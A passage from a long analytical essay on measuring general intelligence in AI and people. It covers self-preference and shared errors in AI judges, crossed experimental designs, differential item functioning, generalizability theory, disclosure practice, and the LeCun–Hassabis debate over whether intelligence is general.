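independent judges. For the three recent models, this gives 3/2.12, or 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a figure of 2.18 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of about 1,000, where independence would predict fewer than one.

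Mixing different kinds of judge makes a panel's errors more independent, because the errors of recent proprietary models and weaker open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to a panel of six proprietary ones, which raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

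### Own text, predictable text and shared errors

A judge may favour a similar model's answer because it mistakes the text for its own, finds the wording predictable, or shares the beliefs the answer expresses. These causes often occur together, since a model's own answer usually has all three features. Two papers from 2024 each emphasised a different cause.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models' preference for their own news summaries correlated with their ability to recognise them.

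*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) links language models' preference for their own answers to how predictable those answers are to them. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a competitor's, but only 42.5% when they preferred the competitor's. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, but most of the models they could examine favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, most of these models treated their own answers and other models' alike. This suggests that a judge needn't recognise a text as its own to favour it.

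Later experiments separated the causes more directly. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave five models multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model explained its choice, then judged its own answer against a competitor's. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect when neither answer was the judge's own, so they probably did not work only by making the answers worse.

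They then tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Once the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Style still mattered in another trial, in which the researchers swapped the two options' explanations. The three larger models were more likely to accept a competitor's correct option when it came with their own explanation.

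*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested recognition and predictability on tasks with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an answer that had failed a criterion. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

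On coding problems, the self-preference ratio for nine open-weight judges was 1.88 when they recognised their own answers and 0.72 when they didn't. When the researchers compared only the answers each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability did not fully explain self-preference in coding. The same comparison gave 0.94 on instructions such as avoiding commas, which leaves no self-preference to explain.

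The evidence that judges recognise their own answers is also ambiguous. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written an answer, and a judge might say yes because the style is familiar or because it would give the same answer. In Mahbub and Feng's rewriting experiment, judges recognised their own answers more often after rewriting had removed the difference in style, which suggests that they relied partly on whether they agreed with the answer. A high ratio for recognised answers could therefore reflect shared errors.

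### When the preference is deserved

A strong model might prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers can be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for programming. In maths, when only one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

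That 97% doesn't rule out bias. If a judge's own answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 such comparisons, it could be right 90% of the time by always voting for itself, without reading either answer. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competitor's is right are more informative. In those cases, the same Qwen model still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions.

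A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one may not be favouring itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each of the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge still voted against the correct one. Across 37,448 comparisons, such votes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was larger for bigger models. On factual questions, it rose from 3 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19 for the largest.

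This result weakens the case for vanity more than the case for similarity. The control removes any favour that the judge would also show to another model's wrong answer, including favour caused by a mistake the two models share. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge. The 89.6% is therefore undeserved credit that the judge would also have given to another model's wrong answers, and shared errors may account for some of it.

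Pombal and colleagues found a larger effect for some newer models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as unrelated models' failing code. It judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so both error rates behind this ratio were small. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared GPT-5 with three models of similar ability, using only tests that both models had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12, with wide margins of error. On a medical benchmark where no program can check the answers, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own failures on that benchmark than with other models'.

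Attempts to reduce self-preference have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before a verdict reduced it, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. A majority vote among five model families cut GPT-5's ratio on its own code from 20 to 4. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the remaining bias to errors that the judges share. Mahbub and Feng argue that nobody can remove self-preference completely, because a judge would have to decide which answer is right without using its own beliefs. An answer key avoids the problem, but people use AI judges mainly for tasks that don't have one.

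### Why similarity raises these scores

Similarity mostly raises scores in these experiments, but the earlier argument about baselines was that a measurer who shares an agent's routines may find it less general. Both can be true because they concern different steps in scoring. A judge without an answer key first has to decide whether an answer is right, and errors it shares with the agent lead it to accept wrong answers. A measurer then decides how much each success should count, and may count a success for less if the method seems ordinary. The AI judges only had to mark answers or choose between them, so they didn't have to take this second step.

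For example, suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 problems, and a judge that shares some of its mistakes accepts 70 answers. If the judge gives half credit for methods it considers routine, and 40 of the accepted answers use such methods, the score is 50. If only 10 do, the score is 65. The same agent and judge can produce a score that is too low or too high, depending on whether the judge takes away more points for routine methods than it adds by accepting wrong answers.

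Predictability can also either raise or lower a score. The judges that Wataoka and colleagues studied gave higher ratings to text they found predictable, while Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power gives a lower score to an outcome the measurer already expected. A judge could, without contradiction, rate a predictable proof as the better of two answers and conclude that finding it took little intelligence.

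The discount also requires the measurer to know the agent's method, which CAPA doesn't reveal. CAPA compares answers, so researchers can use it on models whose internal workings they can't see. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, but the reverse doesn't follow. Two models might repeat the same false statement because it appeared in both sets of training data, even if they represent the subject differently. The addition circuit and the carrying procedure gave the same answers to all sums up to 99 but worked differently. A high CAPA therefore gives reason to suspect a shared representation but doesn't prove one.

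None of these judges measured general intelligence either. They marked individual answers, and the researchers mostly averaged the marks, which reveals little about how evenly an agent succeeds. Shared errors could raise the average while making the agent look less general. Suppose an agent scores 80% in three subjects and 40% in a fourth. If the judge shares many of the agent's errors in the three strong subjects but none in the weak one, it might report 95% in each of those three and 40% in the fourth. The average would rise from 70% to about 81%, but the gap between the strong and weak subjects would grow from 40 points to 55. If the shared errors were all in the weak subject, the agent would look more general than it is.

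An experimenter could test for a discount separately by showing AI judges only answers that a key has confirmed as correct, and asking how much each should count towards general intelligence. Shared errors could not raise the scores, because there would be no wrong answers to accept. If several judges each scored the same set of models and gave less credit to those with which they had a higher CAPA, that would be evidence that similarity can lower a score. The experimenter would still have to find out whether the judges had recognised the methods or just found the answers predictable.

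## Testing a score for dependence on the measurer

An experimenter can test whether a score depends on who assigns it by having several measurers score the same systems on the same tasks. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every measurer scores every system.

### A crossed design

The experimenter first fixes the systems and the tasks, including software versions, settings and task format. They choose measurers that represent the tasks differently, such as AI judges from different developers. Before anyone assigns a score, the experimenter records how similar each measurer is to each system, for example with CAPA, so that they can't later pick whichever similarity measure gives the result they want. Each measurer should also score some answers more than once. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that an AI judge is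 consistent before comparing it with people.

The experimenter then looks for an interaction, which means that the gap between two systems depends on who measures it. Here is an invented example:

| | System A | System B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurer 1 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Measurer 2 | 72 | 58 | 65 |
| Average | 66 | 64 | 65 |

System A resembles measurer 1, and system B resembles measurer 2. Both measurers give an average score of 65, so neither is stricter overall. But scores average 59 when the system resembles the measurer and 71 when it doesn't. Measurer 1 scores B 10 points above A, while measurer 2 scores B 14 points below A. If the measurers differed only in strictness, both would find the same gap between A and B.

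If repeated scoring gives the same results, the scores depend on the measurer, but the table doesn't show which scores are right. If the agreed standard gives A 72 points and B 70, each measurer has scored the system that resembles it 12 points too low. If the standard gives A 60 and B 58, each measurer has scored the similar system correctly and the dissimilar one 12 points too high. All four scores could also be wrong.

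Four scores also cannot support a general claim about similarity. Suppose measurer 1 gives lower scores to long answers, measurer 2 gives lower scores to short ones, A writes long answers and B writes short ones. This could produce exactly the same table even if similarity had no effect. With two measurers and two systems, any interaction must favour either the similar pairs or the dissimilar ones, so it will always look like an effect of similarity.

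With ten measurers and ten systems there are 100 pairs, and answer length is less likely to follow similarity across all of them. The experimenter can then fit a formula such as

score = overall average + system effect + measurer effect + β × similarity + error

In the example, if similarity is 1 for similar pairs and 0 for the others, β is −12. A negative β means that similarity is associated with lower scores. The uncertainty in β should reflect the number of measurers and systems, because a thousand more answers from A and B would still give only four pairs.

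In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged themselves and one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave 8.67 to itself and 7.91 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude gave 8.52 to itself and 8.49 to GPT. Each put itself first, the opposite of the pattern in the invented table, although Claude's lead was well within the margin of error.

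The published averages also make it possible to estimate how much each model favoured itself:

| Model | Score it gave itself | Excess after allowing for strictness | Excess after also allowing for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.71 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.52 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

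The first estimate of the excess assumes that judges differ only in strictness, but they also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it rated itself about as highly as the others, although it had the lowest average across the panel. To allow for this, the last column predicts each judge's score for itself from a straight line fitted to its scores for the other four models. The average excess then falls from 0.54 to 0.21, and GPT accounts for more than half of what remains. With only five models these figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the apparent self-preference came from judges using the scale differently. The invented table doesn't have this problem, because stretching or compressing a scale can't reverse a ranking.

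### Finding the tasks that behave differently

If an interaction appears, the next step is to find out which tasks cause it. Psychologists check test items for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if members of two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability. For example, a wordy maths problem may be harder for people still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at maths.

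One way to detect DIF is to fit the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the number of other items the person got right, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ or β₃ differs clearly from zero, the item shows DIF. β₃ indicates whether the difference between the groups changes with ability.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. Four questions favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. The chatbots got 98% on a question about the conservation of matter, compared with 48% for the students. The students got 92% on a question about how diagrams and symbols represent solutions, compared with 48% for the chatbots.

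As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times, so that any DIF they found would be a false alarm. Three questions produced false alarms in at least eight of these trials, including one of the six that had seemed to favour students. All three had little connection with the rest of the test. The 120 chatbot answer sheets also provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because they came from running six chatbots 20 times each.

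DIF can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. Suppose a system can't read diagrams and every question contains one. It will get few questions right, so the equation will give it a low ability estimate, and no single question will stand out. DIF can show that some tasks favor one group more than other tasks do, but the experimenter needs an outside standard to judge whether the whole test is biased.

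Changing the language of a test can change which items are hard. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave more than 100 models translated versions of the same questions. Some questions became easier or harder when translated, even after they allowed for some languages being harder overall. Some of the 250 maths questions kept almost the same difficulty rank across 11 languages, while others moved through nearly the whole range. The maths difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Hernández-Orallo's generality metric relies on a difficulty scale, so the same pattern of success could look more even on a scale based on one language than on a scale based on another.

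Zheng and Yang (2026, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*) looked for differential item functioning (DIF), here meaning items that favoured particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen. They rescored the models on the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings on five benchmarks barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. But they also compared models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers removed the same number of items at random. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results don't show a general bias towards any one family.

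A good item can show DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) studied 42,180 items written for school tests and found that many of the words linked to DIF came from topics the tests were meant to cover. If one system is good at geometry and another at algebra, questions on both subjects may show DIF. Removing those questions would make both systems look more general, because the test would no longer cover the subject each is weak in.

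### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with human raters, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the systems, the judges, the items and their combinations. In the invented table, the scores' squared differences from their average of 65 add up to 148. Of this, 4 comes from the difference between the systems' averages and none from differences in the measurers' strictness. The other 144, or 97%, comes from the interaction between system and measurer.

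Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to about 350,000 judgments by AI models. The reliability of a comparison between systems is

reliability = V_s / (V_s + V_si/n_i + V_sj/n_j + V_sij/(n_i n_j) + V_e/(n_i n_j n_r))

V_s is the variance between systems, and V_si, V_sj and V_sij are the variances from the interactions of systems with items, with judges, and with both. V_e is random variation between repeats. n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and repeats.

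More items reduce every source of error except V_sj/n_j. A single judge's reliability therefore can't exceed V_s/(V_s + V_sj), however many items the test has. If V_s is 6 and V_sj is 4, the limit is 0.6. A second judge would raise it to 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75.

Anand estimated this limit for MT-Bench with 42 systems. It was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models on the panel. Both values are below the conventional threshold of 0.8. In a smaller trial, judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, and the limit rose to 0.986. But this format introduced another bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

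A large interaction between systems and judges doesn't show that similarity is the cause. In Anand's data, self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the interaction. But judges from different open-weight model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so something that models in a family share seems to affect their scores.

Finding the cause requires more information about each pair. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats the judge's model family as a factor in the experiment and records the probability the judge assigns to the text of each answer. If the apparent favour towards a family shrinks once the analysis accounts for this probability, predictable wording may explain part of it. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares AI judges with an independent judge, such as a person, and finds that models favour their own answers and those of related models.

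The choice of judge can also matter more than the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety benchmark with three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been.

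Higher reliability doesn't guarantee more accurate scores, because judges who share a mistake will agree. On a test of article summaries, Anand went from 10 items to 50 and from one judge to nine. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with human experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Zhu and colleagues note that rotating the judges cancels differences in strictness within a panel but leaves any bias that the whole panel shares.

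### Partial remedies

If judges see only a system's answers, they can't mark it down for using a method they understand. Scoring the same answers with and without a description of the method also gives a direct estimate of the AI effect. But an answer's style may reveal its source, and hiding the source doesn't stop judges from accepting errors they share with the system. Blinding also removes useful information, such as the fact that an adding program only looks up its answers in a table.

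Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training systems on the answers. Zeinfeld and colleagues couldn't rule out that the newest chatbots did well on their tests because they had already seen the questions. But secret tasks still reflect the concepts of the people who wrote them, and outsiders can't check for this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item, which would let outsiders look for DIF. A test's owners could keep each set of tasks secret while they are using it and publish it afterward.

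Another option is to have systems unlike the measurer write the tasks. They may test abilities the measurer wouldn't have thought to test, but their assumptions also shape the tasks. In *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025), the hardest items in a human-written questionnaire did not keep the same order of difficulty in ChatGPT's version. AI systems can also misjudge how hard tasks are for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models consistently underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-item Brazilian exam.

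Using several writers helps only if they differ. The experimenter can check for favouritism by treating each writer as a measurer, giving every system every writer's tasks, and comparing the results. The measurer must also be able to tell whether an answer is correct, which may be difficult if the task uses unfamiliar concepts.

For tests based on Legg and Hutter's measure, the experimenter can change the reference machine, ideally more drastically than Legg and Veness did, and see whether the ranking changes. Even if the ranking stays the same on every machine tried, it could still change on another. Legg and Veness suggest a machine that includes three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the environments resemble the real world. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and someone would have to decide which features of the world to include.

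A computer can sometimes check success without a judge. In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture implied that a function made of polynomials never gives the same output for two different inputs if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample meets this condition but gives the same output for three different inputs.

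Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) says that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. By Tao's count, 1,299 equations had to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

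People could confirm the result without thinking like Fable or knowing how it had worked. Mathematicians explained the example geometrically only afterwards. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, which is why three inputs can share an output. Someone who knows this may find the example less surprising and give less credit for finding it, but the example is still correct. The check doesn't show how to divide the credit between Fable and the people who worked with it.

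Mechanical checks work only for tasks with a precise criterion for success, and they don't determine which tasks should count towards generality. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which someone has to choose. Its example is robots that play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot wins 90% of its handball and badminton matches but 30% of its polo matches, while another wins 60% in every sport. If the sports count equally, the first robot averages 70% and the second 60%. If polo counts for 60% and the other two sports for 20% each, the first robot's average falls to 54%, below the second's 60%.

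Everyone agrees on who won each match. This definition measures average success, but the choice of tasks also affects evenness. If the measurer leaves out polo, the first robot looks as even as the second.

### What to disclose

If a report gave only the averages from the invented table, it would show A at 66 and B at 64. Readers would think the systems were nearly equal and wouldn't know that one measurer had scored B 10 points higher and the other had scored A 14 points higher.

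Published reports often leave out what readers need to spot such a problem. Anand examined 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems. About 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of items, but only 46% reported any uncertainty, 39% identified the judge's exact version, and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated.

A report on general intelligence should include:

- the systems' versions and settings, the tools and memory they could use, and the format of the tasks
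- who wrote or selected the tasks, how much each kind counts, and the difficulty scale or reference machine
- the baseline for success and any credit added or removed because of the system's method
- who the measurers were, the instructions they received, and what they knew about the systems
- the similarity of each measurer to each system, and how the researchers calculated it
- every measurer's score for every system, with results for individual items where possible
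- the number of repeats, and a margin of error that allows for the choice of measurers as well as items
- the standard for calling a score too high or too low, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- how the ranking changes with other reasonable tasks, weights, formats and measurers

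## Whether general intelligence belongs to the system alone

If a score depends on the tasks, their format, the baseline and the judge, general intelligence might not be a property of the system. Some authors think it is a real ability that tests estimate imperfectly. Others think it is an illusion of the people who measure it, a relation between a system and its surroundings, or a mixture of abilities that no single scale can rank.

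### A real ability that tests estimate

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In Spearman's data on schoolchildren, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, and the French marks correlated at 0.88 with the general factor he calculated from all the tests. One explanation is that a single ability contributes to every test.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar and colleagues trace the debate about general intelligence to a dispute between Spearman and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Thomson showed that test scores could be positively correlated without a general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share 36 abilities on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6.

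Correlations between people also miss whatever all people share. People can learn to do many things they did not evolve to do, such as proving theorems and sending probes to other planets. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size, do neither. The breadth of human learning could be a real pattern in Dennett's sense even if many separate mechanisms produce it.

Intelligence can be broad without covering every task. People, for example, can't break a well-designed code without the key. One system can still be broader than another, just as a dictionary with 100,000 words is more complete than one with 1,000, even though both leave words out.

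Dhar and colleagues distinguish generality, the claim that a system performs well on many tasks, from realism, the claim that a single hidden trait causes the good performance. The comparison with chimpanzees supports generality, but Thomson's example shows why it doesn't establish realism. Dhar and colleagues reject realism, partly because AI models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The difference in rankings is weak evidence against a hidden trait, since voters may also reward an agreeable style.

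### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denies even that human intelligence is broad. On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode released on 15 December 2025, he said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion" (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had made a milder version of the point in a talk in Paris, describing human intelligence as quite specialised and "artificial general intelligence" as a misnomer.

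Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes human brains and large AI models come close to this because they approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build 747s.

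In a February reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. It also argues that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

The arithmetic supports their claim about the size of the fraction. An arbitrary rule that assigns a yes or a no to every combination of 47 yes-or-no inputs takes about 1.4 × 10^14 bits to write out. Choi puts the storage in the brain's synapses at about 10^14 bits, so nobody could memorise such a rule.

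Hassabis can reply that his definition allows unlimited memory. But with unlimited memory, a cheap home computer could also run any learning program. Choi notes that a universal machine without a program has an intelligence of zero by his measure, so being approximately a Turing machine doesn't distinguish a person from a computer with no program. Hassabis's point about chess and 747s is stronger, because it concerns what people have learned to do outside the conditions in which they evolved.

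The chess example is also weaker evidence for LeCun's side than it seems. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. That shows a limit on how hard a problem people can solve, but it is little evidence of how evenly their success is spread, which Hernández-Orallo's metric treats as generality. Echolocation, another of their examples, is better evidence because it is a task that bats can do and most people can't do at all.

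If Goldfeder and colleagues are right about blind spots, people overrate human generality because they share the limitations of the humans they measure. People may also underrate it by taking for granted abilities that every human has. The two errors can occur together. Suppose people succeed at 40 of the 100 kinds of task on an agreed list. A human measurer remembers only 25 of the successes, because the rest seem too ordinary to mention, and thinks of only 5 of the 60 failures. The measurer then reports 25 successes in 30 kinds of task, or 83%. This count of successes is too low, but the success rate is more than twice the true 40%.

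However, people can discover some of their blind spots. They found out that bats use echoes, and they can count rules they could never memorise. A measurer can correct for these limits even though they can't overcome them.

### Claims about what AI cannot do

Some arguments in this dispute rest on the weaknesses of AI systems, which have changed quickly. In January, Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In March the leading systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A high score on one set of games can't establish general intelligence, but Hassabis's remark no longer describes current systems.

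Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that systems which generate text piece by piece become unreliable over long tasks, because their errors accumulate. LeCun has expressed this with the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. With one error per 1,000 steps, the chance of completing 5,000 steps correctly is only about 0.7%. But the formula assumes that a single error ruins the result and that the system never corrects one. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which it could not have managed if every early mistake had been fatal.

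Their main practical claim is that specialists will outperform generalists. As they put it, the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Claude Fable, which helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is a general-purpose model, so its breadth didn't prevent an advance in a specialised field. The result doesn't rule out that a model trained only on mathematics at the same cost would have done better.

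### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Both sides accept the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Similar theorems apply to learning.

For example, a program might see three bits and have to predict the fourth. The 16 possible four-bit sequences form eight pairs whose members differ only in the last bit. Whatever the program predicts from the first three bits, it is right for one sequence in the pair and wrong for the other. Every program is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, whether it always predicts 0 or looks carefully for patterns.

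For search, Wolpert and Macready's equation is

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Here a₁ and a₂ are any two search methods, m is the number of different options each has tried, and d is the series of results it has found. Any series of good results is as likely with one method as with the other, once all problems count equally.

The actual world may differ greatly from this average. Among all sequences of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a million have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. Almost all the problems in the average are therefore close to random, so experience doesn't help solve them. In the actual world, dropped objects consistently fall and the seasons recur, so a program that looks for patterns has an advantage over one that doesn't.

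Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment and still separates good agents from bad ones, because it weights the environments unequally. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the no free lunch theorem that no definition of general intelligence can cover everything computable. But the measurer has to choose the weights, and Leike and Hutter's theorems show how much that choice can matter. So although no free lunch doesn't rule out a system being general over some tasks, it gives a good reason to ask "general over which tasks?" whenever someone calls a system general.

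They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But tasks can use the same method, as infinitely many addition problems use carrying. How much a system loses by being general therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. Someone has to decide which tasks are useful, and the paper leaves that question open. If one system learns chemistry in a day and languages in a week, and another does the reverse, a chemist and a translator could disagree about which adapts faster.

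### A relation between a system, its surroundings and an observer

Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, defines intelligence only in relation to an observer. He works with grids of cells like the Game of Life. In one example, virtual robots compete and a referee program is the observer. At each step, the referee classifies the states of a robot and the arena around it. A robot's intelligence is the number of further steps for which the referee still classifies it as alive.

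One objection is that a sequoia outlives a man without being more intelligent. Frosini replies that the contest must include the difficulties the observer cares about; for a chess player, for example, survival means staying in the game.

Under this definition, the referee's concepts directly affect the score. For example, a robot might lose an arm at step 11 and keep fighting until step 30. A referee that recognises robots by their outline would stop seeing it after step 10 and score it 10, while one that recognises them by how they move would score it 30.

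Frosini also proves that an agent can be too intelligent for an observer to make sense of. He calls an agent contradictory if it reacts differently on two occasions that look identical to the observer. Suppose the referee can distinguish three states of the robot and four of the arena, which makes 12 combinations. If the robot scores more than 12 before it dies, the referee must have seen some combination twice. If the robot and the arena always reacted to that combination in the same way, events would repeat forever and the robot would never die. Since it does die, one of them must have reacted differently. Frosini assumes that the arena looks predictable to the referee, so the robot must look contradictory.

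An observer with a coarse representation can therefore mistake a consistent agent for an erratic one. But looking erratic isn't good evidence of intelligence. The theorem would apply equally to a candle that flickers for an hour and goes out, if an observer counted burning as survival.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, emphasise the agent's surroundings instead. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context". Their example is three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto takes wrong turns on his way to a museum in Manhattan but eventually gets there, because the regular street grid limits where he can go. Notto does better because he carries a notebook with directions. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander at random.

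Barack and Jaegle compare these cases to a battery, a wire and a socket that can light a bulb only together, so the disposition to light it belongs to the whole. In the same way, they say, Otto's ability to navigate belongs to Otto and the street grid together.

This raises the problem of where the system ends. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle propose to include surroundings only if they matter for some kinds of task and not others. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen stays outside the system. The street grid helps him navigate but doesn't help him play tennis, so it counts as part of the system that navigates. Barack and Jaegle accept that the boundary will sometimes be vague.

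They conclude that agents in different contexts have no common measure of intelligence, and that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. They imagine Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Each would do badly on a test from the other's world.

But Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons within a fixed context. Otto navigates better with a notebook than without one, by a stated measure such as how often he arrives. A measurer can also replace Otto with someone else in Manhattan. If the second person arrives sooner, the difference comes from the people. The measurer can then repeat the comparison in the woods and in other cities. The resulting list of places where each person succeeds describes that person, although every success also depended on the place. Salt dissolves in water but not in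 oil, and chemists treat this as a fact about salt. An agent's generality could likewise be a fact about the agent, as long as the measurer says which contexts are on the list.

The observer returns in Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*. Their formula combines the quality of a system's knowledge, the quality and speed of its planning, and how much these improve with experience. They measure the quality of knowledge by

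closeness = 1/(1 + distance)

where the distance is between the system's model of the world and the real world. Nobody has a complete description of the real world, so measurers have to use what they know.

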